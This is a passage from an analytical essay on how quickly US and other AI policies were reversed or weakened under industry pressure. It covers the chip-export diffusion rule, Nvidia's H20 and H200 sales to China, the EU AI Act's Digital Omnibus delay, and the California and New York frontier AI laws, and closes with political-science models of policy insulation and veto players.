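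BIS tried once to complete the reversal, with a final rule meant to rescind parts of the diffusion rule and provide a simpler replacement. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) records that BIS sent the rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026. BIS withdrew it about two weeks later.

At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, GAO considered whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress a fast procedure for striking them down. Commerce replied that the press release was a preliminary step and only told the public how the department would use its enforcement discretion.

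GAO agreed with Commerce that the planned rescission was not yet final, but found that the order not to enforce the rule was final. That order applied to every exporter, was not part of any process that might change it, and suspended licensing duties that the rule would otherwise have imposed. Commerce had also told GAO that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties," which undercut its own argument. GAO contrasted the order with a grace period on student loans, during which the Education Department held off penalties but borrowers still owed every payment. In May 2026, a year after the announcement, GAO concluded that Commerce had to submit the press release to Congress before the policy could take effect.

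The decision embarrassed Commerce but did not force it to act. GAO cannot order an agency to enforce a rule, and the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing whether agencies have complied with the Act. If Commerce had submitted the press release, Congress could have passed a resolution to disapprove it, but Trump could have vetoed the resolution.

Leaving the rule in the Code had some effect on exporters. After GAO's decision, the law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking transactions against the diffusion rule. The government has five years to bring an export-control case, so a company that relied on the press release in 2025 could in theory face a penalty from a later administration. A cautious company might therefore comply with parts of the rule even though the government was not enforcing it.

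Officials may also have created a gap in older controls. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month period when foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could have bought advanced Nvidia chips without a license. BIS stated on May 31, 2026 that such sales required a license, and Trump officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed. One plausible cause is that the diffusion rule had replaced earlier license requirements in the Code, so when officials declined to enforce it, companies were unsure what applied instead. Nobody has established this, but it fits Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which describes how BIS later restored "prior license requirements" for several groups of countries.

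The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after the press release. This interim final rule took effect on the day of publication and invited comments for the following 60 days. In it, BIS acknowledged that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced." But the new rule also restored part of the old one's purpose. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there will divert them, though it largely spares American companies. It also covers foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms.

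### Why export controls need so little procedure

GAO cited the APA's notice-and-comment requirements as the steps Commerce would need to take to repeal the diffusion rule. In November Commerce skipped the advance notice, which was lawful because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, formal hearings and judicial review. That act is the basis for American controls on civilian technology with military uses.

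Repealing an ordinary regulation takes a new rulemaking, but BIS can publish a change to an export control and put it into effect the same day. BIS doesn't have to answer objections, and a company or advocacy group cannot ask a court to strike down the change under the APA for being badly reasoned. A plaintiff can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers, but those cases are much harder to win. The act does require the executive branch to notify two congressional committees of planned amendments to the export regulations and explain their purpose. A committee that finds the explanation poor can complain or hold a hearing.

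There are good reasons for the exemption, but they apply mostly to tightening a control. Advance notice of a new control would give foreign buyers weeks to stock up, and a full public explanation might reveal what the government knows about a weapons program. The exemption also applies when BIS loosens a control, even though buyers then have no reason to rush before the change and a comment period would mainly add delay.

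The exemption from the usual procedure also helped Biden's officials, who could issue the diffusion rule in their final week without first publishing a proposal. The rule was about as easy to undo as it had been to create, so it was hardly entrenched by Levinson and Sachs's second measure.

### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's leading AI chips, built the H20 as a weaker model for Chinese customers that stayed within American performance limits. In April 2025 the government told the company by letter that it would need a license to sell the chip in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose this kind of control on a single firm without publishing a rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dined at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, a few days earlier, and press reports said that the White House had dropped the plan as a result. The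 government imposed the requirement anyway, so if Huang lobbied against it at the dinner, he did not prevent it.

Nvidia first announced a $5.5 billion write-down (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*) but eventually took a $4.5 billion charge (Fortune, 2025). Huang criticized the policy in public as well as in private, calling export control "a failure" and arguing that it encouraged China to develop its own chips. Officials who were not in his private meetings could therefore hear and answer his case.

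Huang met Trump at the White House on July 10. Four days later, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would receive licenses. BIS issued the first licenses in August, two days after Huang and Trump met again. The license requirement stayed in place throughout. Officials changed only how they would answer applications, so they didn't have to repeal a rule or publish anything.

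In return, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had negotiated him down. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation setting out the arrangement. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a license application. In an ordinary rulemaking, the agency would have had to address both objections in writing.

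Huang's access to Trump is one of several explanations for the H20 reversal. Lutnick said it was connected to a deal with Beijing over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. Some of Trump's advisers, including Sacks, also thought that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But Trump and Huang do seem to have settled the price in conversation.

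The H200 decision is a clearer test because it went against a published policy. The chip is much more powerful than the H20, and under rules dating from 2022 and 2023, BIS reviewed applications to sell such chips to China with a presumption of denial. Trump's administration had kept that policy for almost a year. On December 3, 2025, Trump met Huang to discuss export controls, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Jensen Huang Held White House, Capitol Meetings on Export Controls* (2025). Huang also spoke privately with senators that day. The National (2025) quotes Warren's complaint that Huang should testify "publicly and under oath" but was instead "pushing his agenda in secret meetings." It also mentions White House officials who had security concerns about selling advanced chips to China.

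Five days later Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with the government taking 25%. BIS published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) 38 days later, on January 15. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* traces the regulation to Trump's announcement. The regulation replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, if they were commercially available in the United States.

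The regulation added conditions that the announcement had lacked. For example, the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, according to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." This gave the public a reason for the policy, but no official had to weigh it against the evidence for the old policy, and no court could review whether it was adequate.

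The revenue share also took a more conventional form. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the rule came out in parallel with a tariff on chips with the same performance thresholds. Because a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing before it goes to China, the government can collect its share as an import duty and avoid the ban on export taxes. Officials evidently had to deal with a legal problem they had left alone in August once they wrote the policy down. Writing it down also gave the standing of a federal regulation to a decision that probably owed much to private access.

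### What the licenses led to

Kessler then pressed his BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In March 2026, Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks asked Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's remarks about chip smuggling had misled the officials who granted the licenses. They wrote days after prosecutors had charged three men tied to an Nvidia customer with smuggling, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). Private persuasion had a drawback here, because there was no public docket where someone who knew better could have corrected any wrong impression Huang gave officials.

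The scale of the approvals became public only on November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legislative power to release export license records, which are normally confidential. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that BIS had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China in six months. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approved buyers included Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some recipients were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses.

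EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (2026) reports that the approvals began in December 2025, so some came before the January rule. Those may have been for weaker chips that BIS was already licensing. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped." In July, Kessler had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

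By the summer of 2026, the reversal had therefore done little harm or good, and American procedure was only a small part of the reason. Beijing had been wary of Nvidia's products since at least the summer of 2025, when its internet regulator summoned the company over possible security flaws in the H20 (Fortune, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, 2025). The Chinese government, which had its own chip industry to protect, may have been a bigger obstacle than the American licensing system.

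Pressure for tighter controls came from a scandal. Huang resigned on November 12 after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a former executive of Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips. American authorities suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, although the FBI has assessed that the evidence does not show she was an officer or asset. *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) reports that Trump urged Nvidia's board to take Huang back, and that it did so on November 23. Commerce released the rule on foreign data centers between his resignation and his return. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

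In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual way for an agency to describe its own regulation. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI. The two offices apparently took control of a subject on which BIS had been granting licenses in bulk, though no official has explained the wording. None of the changes BIS listed in the rule's summary withdraws the January policy on the H200.

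Huang appeared for questioning on Capitol Hill on December 1 (PBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang appears for questioning on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Three House committees had arranged to interview him behind closed doors, and the Senate Banking Committee had scheduled a public hearing on export controls for December 3. Warren had called for such testimony a year earlier, before Trump's H200 decision.

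### Comparing the three cases

| | Executive Order 14110 | Diffusion rule | Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Executive order | Interim final rule | H20: letter to one company. H200: published licensing policy |
| Steps behind it | President's signature; assigned duties for many agencies | Publication in the Federal Register; comments after issue | H20: none in public. H200: rules from 2022 and 2023 |
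| Who pressed for change | Trump's campaign and party | Chip companies; the new administration | Huang, in public and in meetings with Trump |
| Time to reverse | Hours after the change of president | Four months to end enforcement in practice; 18 more to repeal | H20: about three months. H200: five days from meeting to announcement, 38 more to a rule |
| Steps in the reversal | One signature, then a review of agency actions | Press release; an abandoned draft; an interim final rule | H20: new answers to license applications. H200: social media post, then a final rule |
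| What survived | Guidance on agencies' own use of AI; the testing center under a new name | License requirements for some countries at risk of diversion | The need for a license; conditions on buyers and testing |

These three cases are not enough to measure how much protection procedure gives. They were chosen because an administration reversed them, so the comparison leaves out policies that officials wanted to drop but kept because reversing them was too much work. All three reversals also happened under one president, who was unusually willing to act first and complete the procedures later.

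Even a few cases can disprove a general claim, such as that a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations is safe until an agency formally repeals it. The diffusion rule stayed in the Code for eighteen months after Commerce told its staff to ignore it. Its formal status slowed the repeal and left exporters with some legal risk, but did not keep the rule enforced.

Only the Nvidia decisions closely resemble the events of May 2026. On the H20 and the H200, the administration abandoned positions it had adopted or kept, shortly after the president spoke with the head of Nvidia, the company with the most to gain. Trump's repeal of Biden's order was different because his party had promised it in writing, voters had the chance to object, and the new president then kept the promise. Whatever one thinks of the result, that is how an executive order is supposed to end. The reversal of the diffusion rule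 was mostly similar to that repeal, since the same election had replaced the government that wrote the rule and much of the industry's opposition was public.

That makes the H200 decision the most informative of these, though its timing is only circumstantial evidence that the meeting caused it. Occhino cites a *Financial Times* report that Huang's efforts to persuade Trump frustrated national security officials, which suggests they thought his access mattered. But Trump was also trying to preserve a trade truce with China, so he might have allowed the sales without the meeting.

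If access did decide the matter, the published policy delayed the change by little more than five weeks. But the policy lacked the protections that usually make a regulation hard to undo, so its quick reversal is weak evidence about how long rules that a court can review would last. Some lawmakers have responded by proposing to write the chip limits into statute, so that the president could not lift them by changing a licensing policy.

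## AI rules passed by legislatures under the same pressure

If Frazier and Rozenshtein are right that stability in AI policy has to come from Congress, rules a legislature has passed should withstand private pressure better than an unsigned order. The European Union, California and New York have passed such rules, and technology companies tried to delay or weaken each of them.

### Thirteen months to move a date in Europe

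The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its heaviest duties, such as risk management, record keeping and human oversight, fall on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. The act entered into force in August 2024. The duties for listed uses were due to apply on August 2, 2026, and those for products a year later.

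In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop," according to Euronews (2025). Their open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen covered both the high-risk duties and those for general-purpose AI models, which were about to start. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that the Commission would not agree to a general grace period at that stage. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include the American companies Alphabet, Meta and Apple, also lobbied for relief, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

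The companies had a good practical argument. Under the act, officials presume that a company complies if it follows official technical standards, but those standards did not exist. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), records that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, the bodies had published only one standard.

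On November 19, 2025, the Commission changed course and proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the act. It would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates, according to EPRS's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the proposal with lobbyists' requests. It quotes CCIA and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE asking for a delay of at least 12 months after standards or guidance became available. The proposal closely resembles these requests, but this is weak evidence of influence, because missing standards would have been a reason for delay even if nobody had lobbied.

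The groups have a stronger case on registration. A company can avoid the high-risk duties for a system that falls under a listed use if it decides the system poses no significant risk, but it must then register the system in a public database. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to abolish registration, and the Commission proposed deleting this duty, a change that the delay in standards doesn't explain.

The proposal then needed approval from the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The Council agreed on its position on March 13, 2026, and two parliamentary committees followed on March 18, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The full Parliament adopted its position on March 26 by 569 votes to 45, replacing the link to standards with fixed dates, the Cyprus News Agency reported.

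The hardest dispute was over industrial AI. At the Hanover trade fair in April, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to free it from the "restrictive framework of AI regulation." Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reports that the member states nevertheless refused on April 23 to weaken those rules. Two weeks later, negotiators agreed to take machinery out of the act's directly applicable high-risk regime. The German machinery association VDMA had asked for this change in a paper available in Germany's public lobbying register. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed the result as "a major win" for manufacturers but complained that medical devices had been left out.

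The Parliament gave the amendments final approval on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on June 29. The amendments entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
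| Two-year pause for high-risk systems | 16 months for listed uses, 12 months for AI in products |
| Two-year pause for general-purpose models | None; the duties began in August 2025 |
| No registration for systems that companies judge not to be high-risk | Registration stays, with less information to file |
| Machinery outside the high-risk regime | Granted, but the Commission must write equivalent safeguards into machinery law by August 2028 |
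| The same treatment for medical devices | Refused, though the Commission may limit duplicate duties |

The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a ban the companies had not requested in their letter. Supporters of the AI Act could get something in return for their votes because the Commission needed them before August 2. Supporters of the frontier AI order had nothing to trade in Washington on May 21, because Trump did not need their agreement to cancel the signing.

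The European delay does not look like a personalized reversal, because the executives published their letter and the case for delay depended on missed deadlines that anyone could check. But the campaign also involved private access. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of the Parliament since the 2024 election, compared with one in the whole previous term. The count indicates how much effort Meta made, but not whether the meetings gained it anything. Merz had far more influence than any lobbyist, but he needed the support of other governments and the Parliament, and he won an exemption for only one industry.

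The slow procedure also left companies unsure which date to prepare for in the year before the amendments passed. If the talks had lasted another week or two, companies would have faced legal duties without the standards they needed to meet them.

Critics disagree about whether the outcome was too lenient. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real." Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a person and never triggers the emergency brake. They argue that technical standards cannot fill the gap until 2028, because they cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

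The Commission now has to write those machinery safeguards itself, which moves an important decision from a legislature to a smaller group of officials. In June von der Leyen chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, to advise the Commission on industrial AI. *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reports the objections. The appointment could give Siemens a say in what replaces the old rules, but it cannot explain the machinery exemption, which negotiators had already agreed on by then.

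### One signature in Sacramento

California's SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins in August 2024, but like other state bills, it still needed the governor's signature.

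Governor Gavin Newsom then had a month to decide. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, and eight other members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom asking him to veto it. Musk and more than a hundred employees of leading AI companies supported it. Anthropic, which had won amendments during the summer, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

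Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In a published message, he objected that it covered models based on their cost and size rather than how people used them, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security." Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but California's legislature has not overridden one in more than forty years.

Like the May cancellation, the veto let one person stop a policy that others had spent months negotiating. But most of the lobbying was public, and Newsom had to return the bill with his objections, which gave Wiener something specific to answer. Newsom also asked a group of academics to recommend an alternative, and Wiener used their June 2025 report in drafting a new bill, SB 53.

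Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and special liability for catastrophes. Supporters of SB 1047 can fairly say that the veto lost them the bill's strongest protections, though Newsom's defenders can reply that SB 53 had better evidence behind it and less opposition from the industry. Wiener was able to pass a second version because he still had his seat and a majority willing to vote for it.

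### A law rewritten after it passed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with well over two thirds of the votes in each house. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December.

New York's procedure gives the governor considerable power in those months. She can tell a bill's sponsors that she will sign only if they promise to amend it, and the legislature passes the agreed changes the following year. Sponsors usually accept, since the alternative is a veto and the legislature very rarely overrides one. The bargaining happens in private, after the public votes.

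Technology companies and investors lobbied Hochul to change the bill, while more than 150 parents urged her in a letter to sign it unchanged. In December, the press reported that her office had drafted a version replacing most of the bill with language from California's SB 53, but the final agreement was a compromise.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Agreement with Hochul |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
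| Which developers it covers | Those that spend heavily on training | Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Dedicated state office | None | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The ban on releasing dangerous models was the provision most likely to stop a company from doing something profitable. The sponsors did keep a reporting deadline much shorter than California's 15 days, and the new office gave the state staff to follow the industry.

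Outsiders can compare the two texts, but they can't tell which changes lobbyists requested and which Hochul wanted anyway. She also had a reasonable public argument for matching California, because companies would otherwise have to follow two sets of rules. A large majority in the legislature ensured that some version of the RAISE Act became law but did not protect its strictest provision.

### Attempts to override the states

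Companies that lose a legislative fight in a state can ask the federal government to override the result. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Legislators may approve such provisions without having read them. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, said afterward that she had not known the AI provision was there.

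Ted Cruz, the provision's main sponsor in the Senate, negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on artists' likenesses. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal, and early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Support for state AI laws was weaker than the count suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. But governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups had time to voice their opposition publicly and reach senators, which they could not have done if the decision had been made during a phone call.

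Republican leaders considered adding a similar measure to the annual defense bill that autumn but again failed to find enough support. On December 11, 2025, Trump tried to achieve part of the same goal by executive order. He told the Attorney General to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Sacks, who was still the White House's AI adviser, had pressed for the order, which gave him a formal role in carrying it out.

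Here the legislative route protected policy from someone with close access to the president. Trump could direct federal lawyers and grants, but he could not repeal a state law. Overriding one would require Congress to pass a statute, or a court to find that the state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with existing federal law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The Justice Department set up its task force that month. The order could still have had some effect without a court victory, because a threatened lawsuit can make a state hesitate to pass or enforce a law.

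### Chip limits that lawmakers tried to put into statute

Export controls on AI chips are a less encouraging example. In October 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the defense bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia and Sacks opposed it. In December, negotiators from the two chambers left the act out of the final bill.

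Huang met with Trump and senators in Washington on December 3. Reports that the GAIN AI Act had been dropped from the defense bill appeared the same day, so those meetings probably came too late to be decisive, although Nvidia had been lobbying for months. The venue matters more than the date, because a handful of congressional leaders settle the final defense bill in private and members then vote on the whole package. A senator who wanted the act would have had to vote against the entire bill to protest its removal.

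After Trump allowed H200 sales, House Foreign Affairs chairman Brian Mast proposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block exports of advanced chips, much as it can with arms sales. His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. It still has to pass both chambers, and the president can veto it.

### A statute that nobody enforced

In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The Senate passed the package containing the law 79 to 18, and President Biden signed it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline for the sale. Companies that kept distributing the app faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user.

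On his first day in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days. The statute allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was already well advanced. Trump extended his pause several times, until a group of mostly American investors took control of a new company running the American app in January 2026. Attorney General Pam Bondi also wrote to Apple, Google and others that they had broken no law by continuing to carry TikTok and that the government was giving up any claims against them. These letters did not become public until July 2025, after a records request.

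Private access may have contributed to the change. Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but in March 2024 he opposed a ban, shortly after meeting Jeff Yass, a Republican donor whose investment firm owned a large stake in ByteDance. Trump said Yass had not mentioned TikTok. TikTok's chief executive visited Trump at Mar-a-Lago that December, while the case was before the Supreme Court. But Trump also believed the app had helped him with young voters, and he had campaigned openly on saving it.

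Whatever the cause, the law went unenforced for a year despite the votes in Congress and the Supreme Court's ruling. The administration used much the same method as it had with the diffusion rule. The law probably still helped bring about a sale eventually, because ByteDance could not be sure the next administration would keep ignoring it.

A president could suspend the TikTok law this way because the Justice Department, which answers to him, was the only body that could seek the penalties. In California and New York, the attorneys general who bring cases under SB 53 and the RAISE Act are elected separately from the governor. An attorney general can also decline to sue, but a company that has persuaded the governor would still have to persuade the attorney general.

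## What formal models say about binding later decisions

The choice of who enforces a law, as in California and New York, can affect how well it survives. Political scientists began building models of such design choices in the 1980s. They wanted to know how people in power can bind their successors, and when they would want to.

### Steering agencies in advance

*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) starts with a coalition of the House, the Senate and the president that has just passed a law. Each of the three wants policy as close as possible to its own ideal, and each can block new legislation. An agency has to carry out the law, and it may prefer a different policy.

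Attempts to overrule a disobedient agency often fail. Suppose that air pollution rules can run from 0 (lax) to 10 (strict). The House wants 8, the Senate 4 and the president 2, and they settle on 4. If the agency then adopts 6, the House prefers 6 to the original deal and will block any bill to return to 4. The coalition cannot recover its agreement, even though everyone can see what the agency did and nobody's preferences have changed. These numbers are invented, but the article makes the same argument with two-dimensional diagrams.

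The coalition therefore has to constrain the agency before it acts. If the agency must announce its plans and take comments, politicians get an early warning. These steps also give the groups that stand to lose time to mobilize while the old policy is still in force. Lawmakers can also "stack the deck" by deciding who supplies the agency's information, who bears the burden of proof and whose consent the agency needs. In a 1987 article, the same three scholars had argued that a coalition can guide an agency this way without its members watching, or even knowing, what the agency does. They predict that policy will keep following the wishes of the favored groups long after the law passes, and will drift only if those groups change their minds or disappear.

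Their main case is the Clean Air Act. In 1972 a court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to stop air quality from declining even in places that met national standards, a requirement that, on their reading, Congress had not intended. Congress amended the act five years later but left the substance of the EPA's resulting rules mostly unchanged because the House benefited from them. Many of the fights were over procedure. For example, the House wanted a short warranty on cars' pollution controls, which the EPA could lengthen only if the Federal Trade Commission agreed. The commission had already warned that such warranties might hurt independent mechanics, so requiring its consent was almost the same as choosing the short warranty. The final law set an intermediate period and gave the commission no veto. The dispute over whether Commerce or the NSA should run AI model reviews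 was similar, since each agency's leanings were known in advance.

Some evidence goes against the theory. Woods analyzed a survey of state administrators and found that where agencies had to analyze the costs, risks or economic effects of proposed rules, administrators perceived less influence from elected officials, not more. The link was clearest for cost-benefit tests. The survey measured perceptions, and the correlation doesn't show that the requirements caused the difference. But someone worried about personal pressure might welcome this result, because a procedure that fails to give politicians control over an agency may still protect the agency from their pressure.

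McCubbins and colleagues also note that a president can fire agency heads and issue executive orders without anyone else's agreement, and they conclude that Congress has more reason than the president to care about procedure. On that view, White House staff who want an AI policy to last should not expect the president to share their interest in procedures that bind the president.

### Insulating policy from the next government

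Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford, added rivals who may take over the government. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) quotes Moe's work from 1989 onward at length. Moe assumes that interest groups compete for control of public authority. The winners can design an agency however they like, but they don't own it, and whoever wins next can legally wreck it.

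In Moe's account, a group that expects to hold power only briefly tries to protect its agency from later opponents. It writes a detailed mandate, hires professionals who will defend their own autonomy, limits political oversight and gives the courts a larger role. It puts these protections in a statute because the many veto points in American lawmaking make a law hard to repeal once it has passed. The protections restrict the agency's supporters as well as its opponents. Moe predicts that the resulting agencies will have structures that nobody would choose on technical grounds, and he cites the EPA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission as examples.

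The Administrative Procedure Act may itself have started this way. Levinson and Sachs recount the argument that Democrats supported it in 1946 because they expected to lose the White House two years later. A Republican president could have undone much of the New Deal just by appointing hostile agency heads, and the act's procedures would slow those appointees down. (Truman won in 1948 after all.)

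De Figueiredo objects that Moe treats political uncertainty as a constant, when some groups regularly alternate in power and others almost never hold it. In his model, group A holds power in each period with probability γ and group B with probability 1 − γ. The group in power puts its own program in place and decides whether to overturn its rival's. A program that stands alone is worth 1 to its owner in that period. If both programs stand, each owner gets β, which is between 0 and 1. The groups discount each later period by a factor δ, so a benefit one period away counts for slightly less than the same benefit now.

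The groups might reach an understanding that neither will overturn the other's program as long as the other has shown the same restraint. A group in power that breaks the understanding gains 1 − β today but afterward gets nothing whenever it is out of power. The payoffs imply that the understanding can hold only if β is at least 1 − δm, where m is the weaker group's chance of holding power. If δ is 0.9, evenly matched groups need a β of at least 0.55. If one group holds power 90% of the time, β must be at least 0.91, because the dominant group has little reason to fear retaliation. Uncertainty about who will win therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, contrary to what Moe's theory suggests.

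In a second version of the model, each group can insulate its program when it first holds power. Insulation is permanent but reduces the program's value to a fraction α. If β is 0.5, δ is 0.9, and the rival does not insulate and overturns whatever it can, the payoffs imply that a group with a 10% chance of holding power in any period would sacrifice up to 68% of its program's value to protect it. A group with a 50% chance would give up at most 29%, and one with a 90% chance about 5%. de Figueiredo therefore predicts that mainly weak groups will insulate their programs, while strong groups will leave their agencies free to act.

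He offers two historical examples. Republicans controlled both houses in eighteen of the thirty Congresses from 1871 to 1931, and Democrats in only five. The parties mostly reversed each other's tariffs until 1934, when the Democrats moved much of the power to set them from Congress to the president. Radio broadcasters, by contrast, faced almost no organized opposition in 1927 and were content with a new commission that had wide discretion to act in the "public interest." Two cases he chose himself are a weak test, but the tariff example is instructive for AI policy because the Democrats protected low tariffs from a hostile Congress by giving the decision to one person, which is the arrangement most exposed to a private call.

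### Who has to agree

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) defines veto players as the people or bodies whose agreement is required to change a policy. Tsebelis assumes that each accepts a proposal only if it prefers the proposal to the status quo. The proposals that all of them would accept form the "winset," and a policy is stable when this set is small. The winset shrinks when there are more veto players, when their preferences are further apart, and when the members of a collective player, such as a party, agree more closely. Whoever makes the proposal can choose their favorite from the winset.

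Suppose a 90-day review window is in force and the president prefers 14 days. A president acting alone can set it to 14. If an official who prefers 60 days must also agree, the president can get 30 but nothing shorter, because the official would rather keep 90 than accept a window more than 30 days below 60. If the official preferred 75 days, the shortest window the president could get would be 60.

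Adding a third official, who prefers 40 days, to the case where the second prefers 60 does not change the result, because the third would accept anything from 30 to 90 days. Tsebelis uses the term absorption for this situation, in which a veto player whose preferences lie among those of the others adds no stability. Counting signatures on a clearance form can therefore be very misleading, since one official with a secure job and different views from the president's may protect a policy better than five cabinet secretaries who agree with the president.

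He predicts that many veto players with distant preferences will prevent large changes, but that a single veto player may or may not make them. By his count, the United States and Italy have many veto players in lawmaking, while Britain and Greece each have one. An American executive order, however, involves only one veto player.

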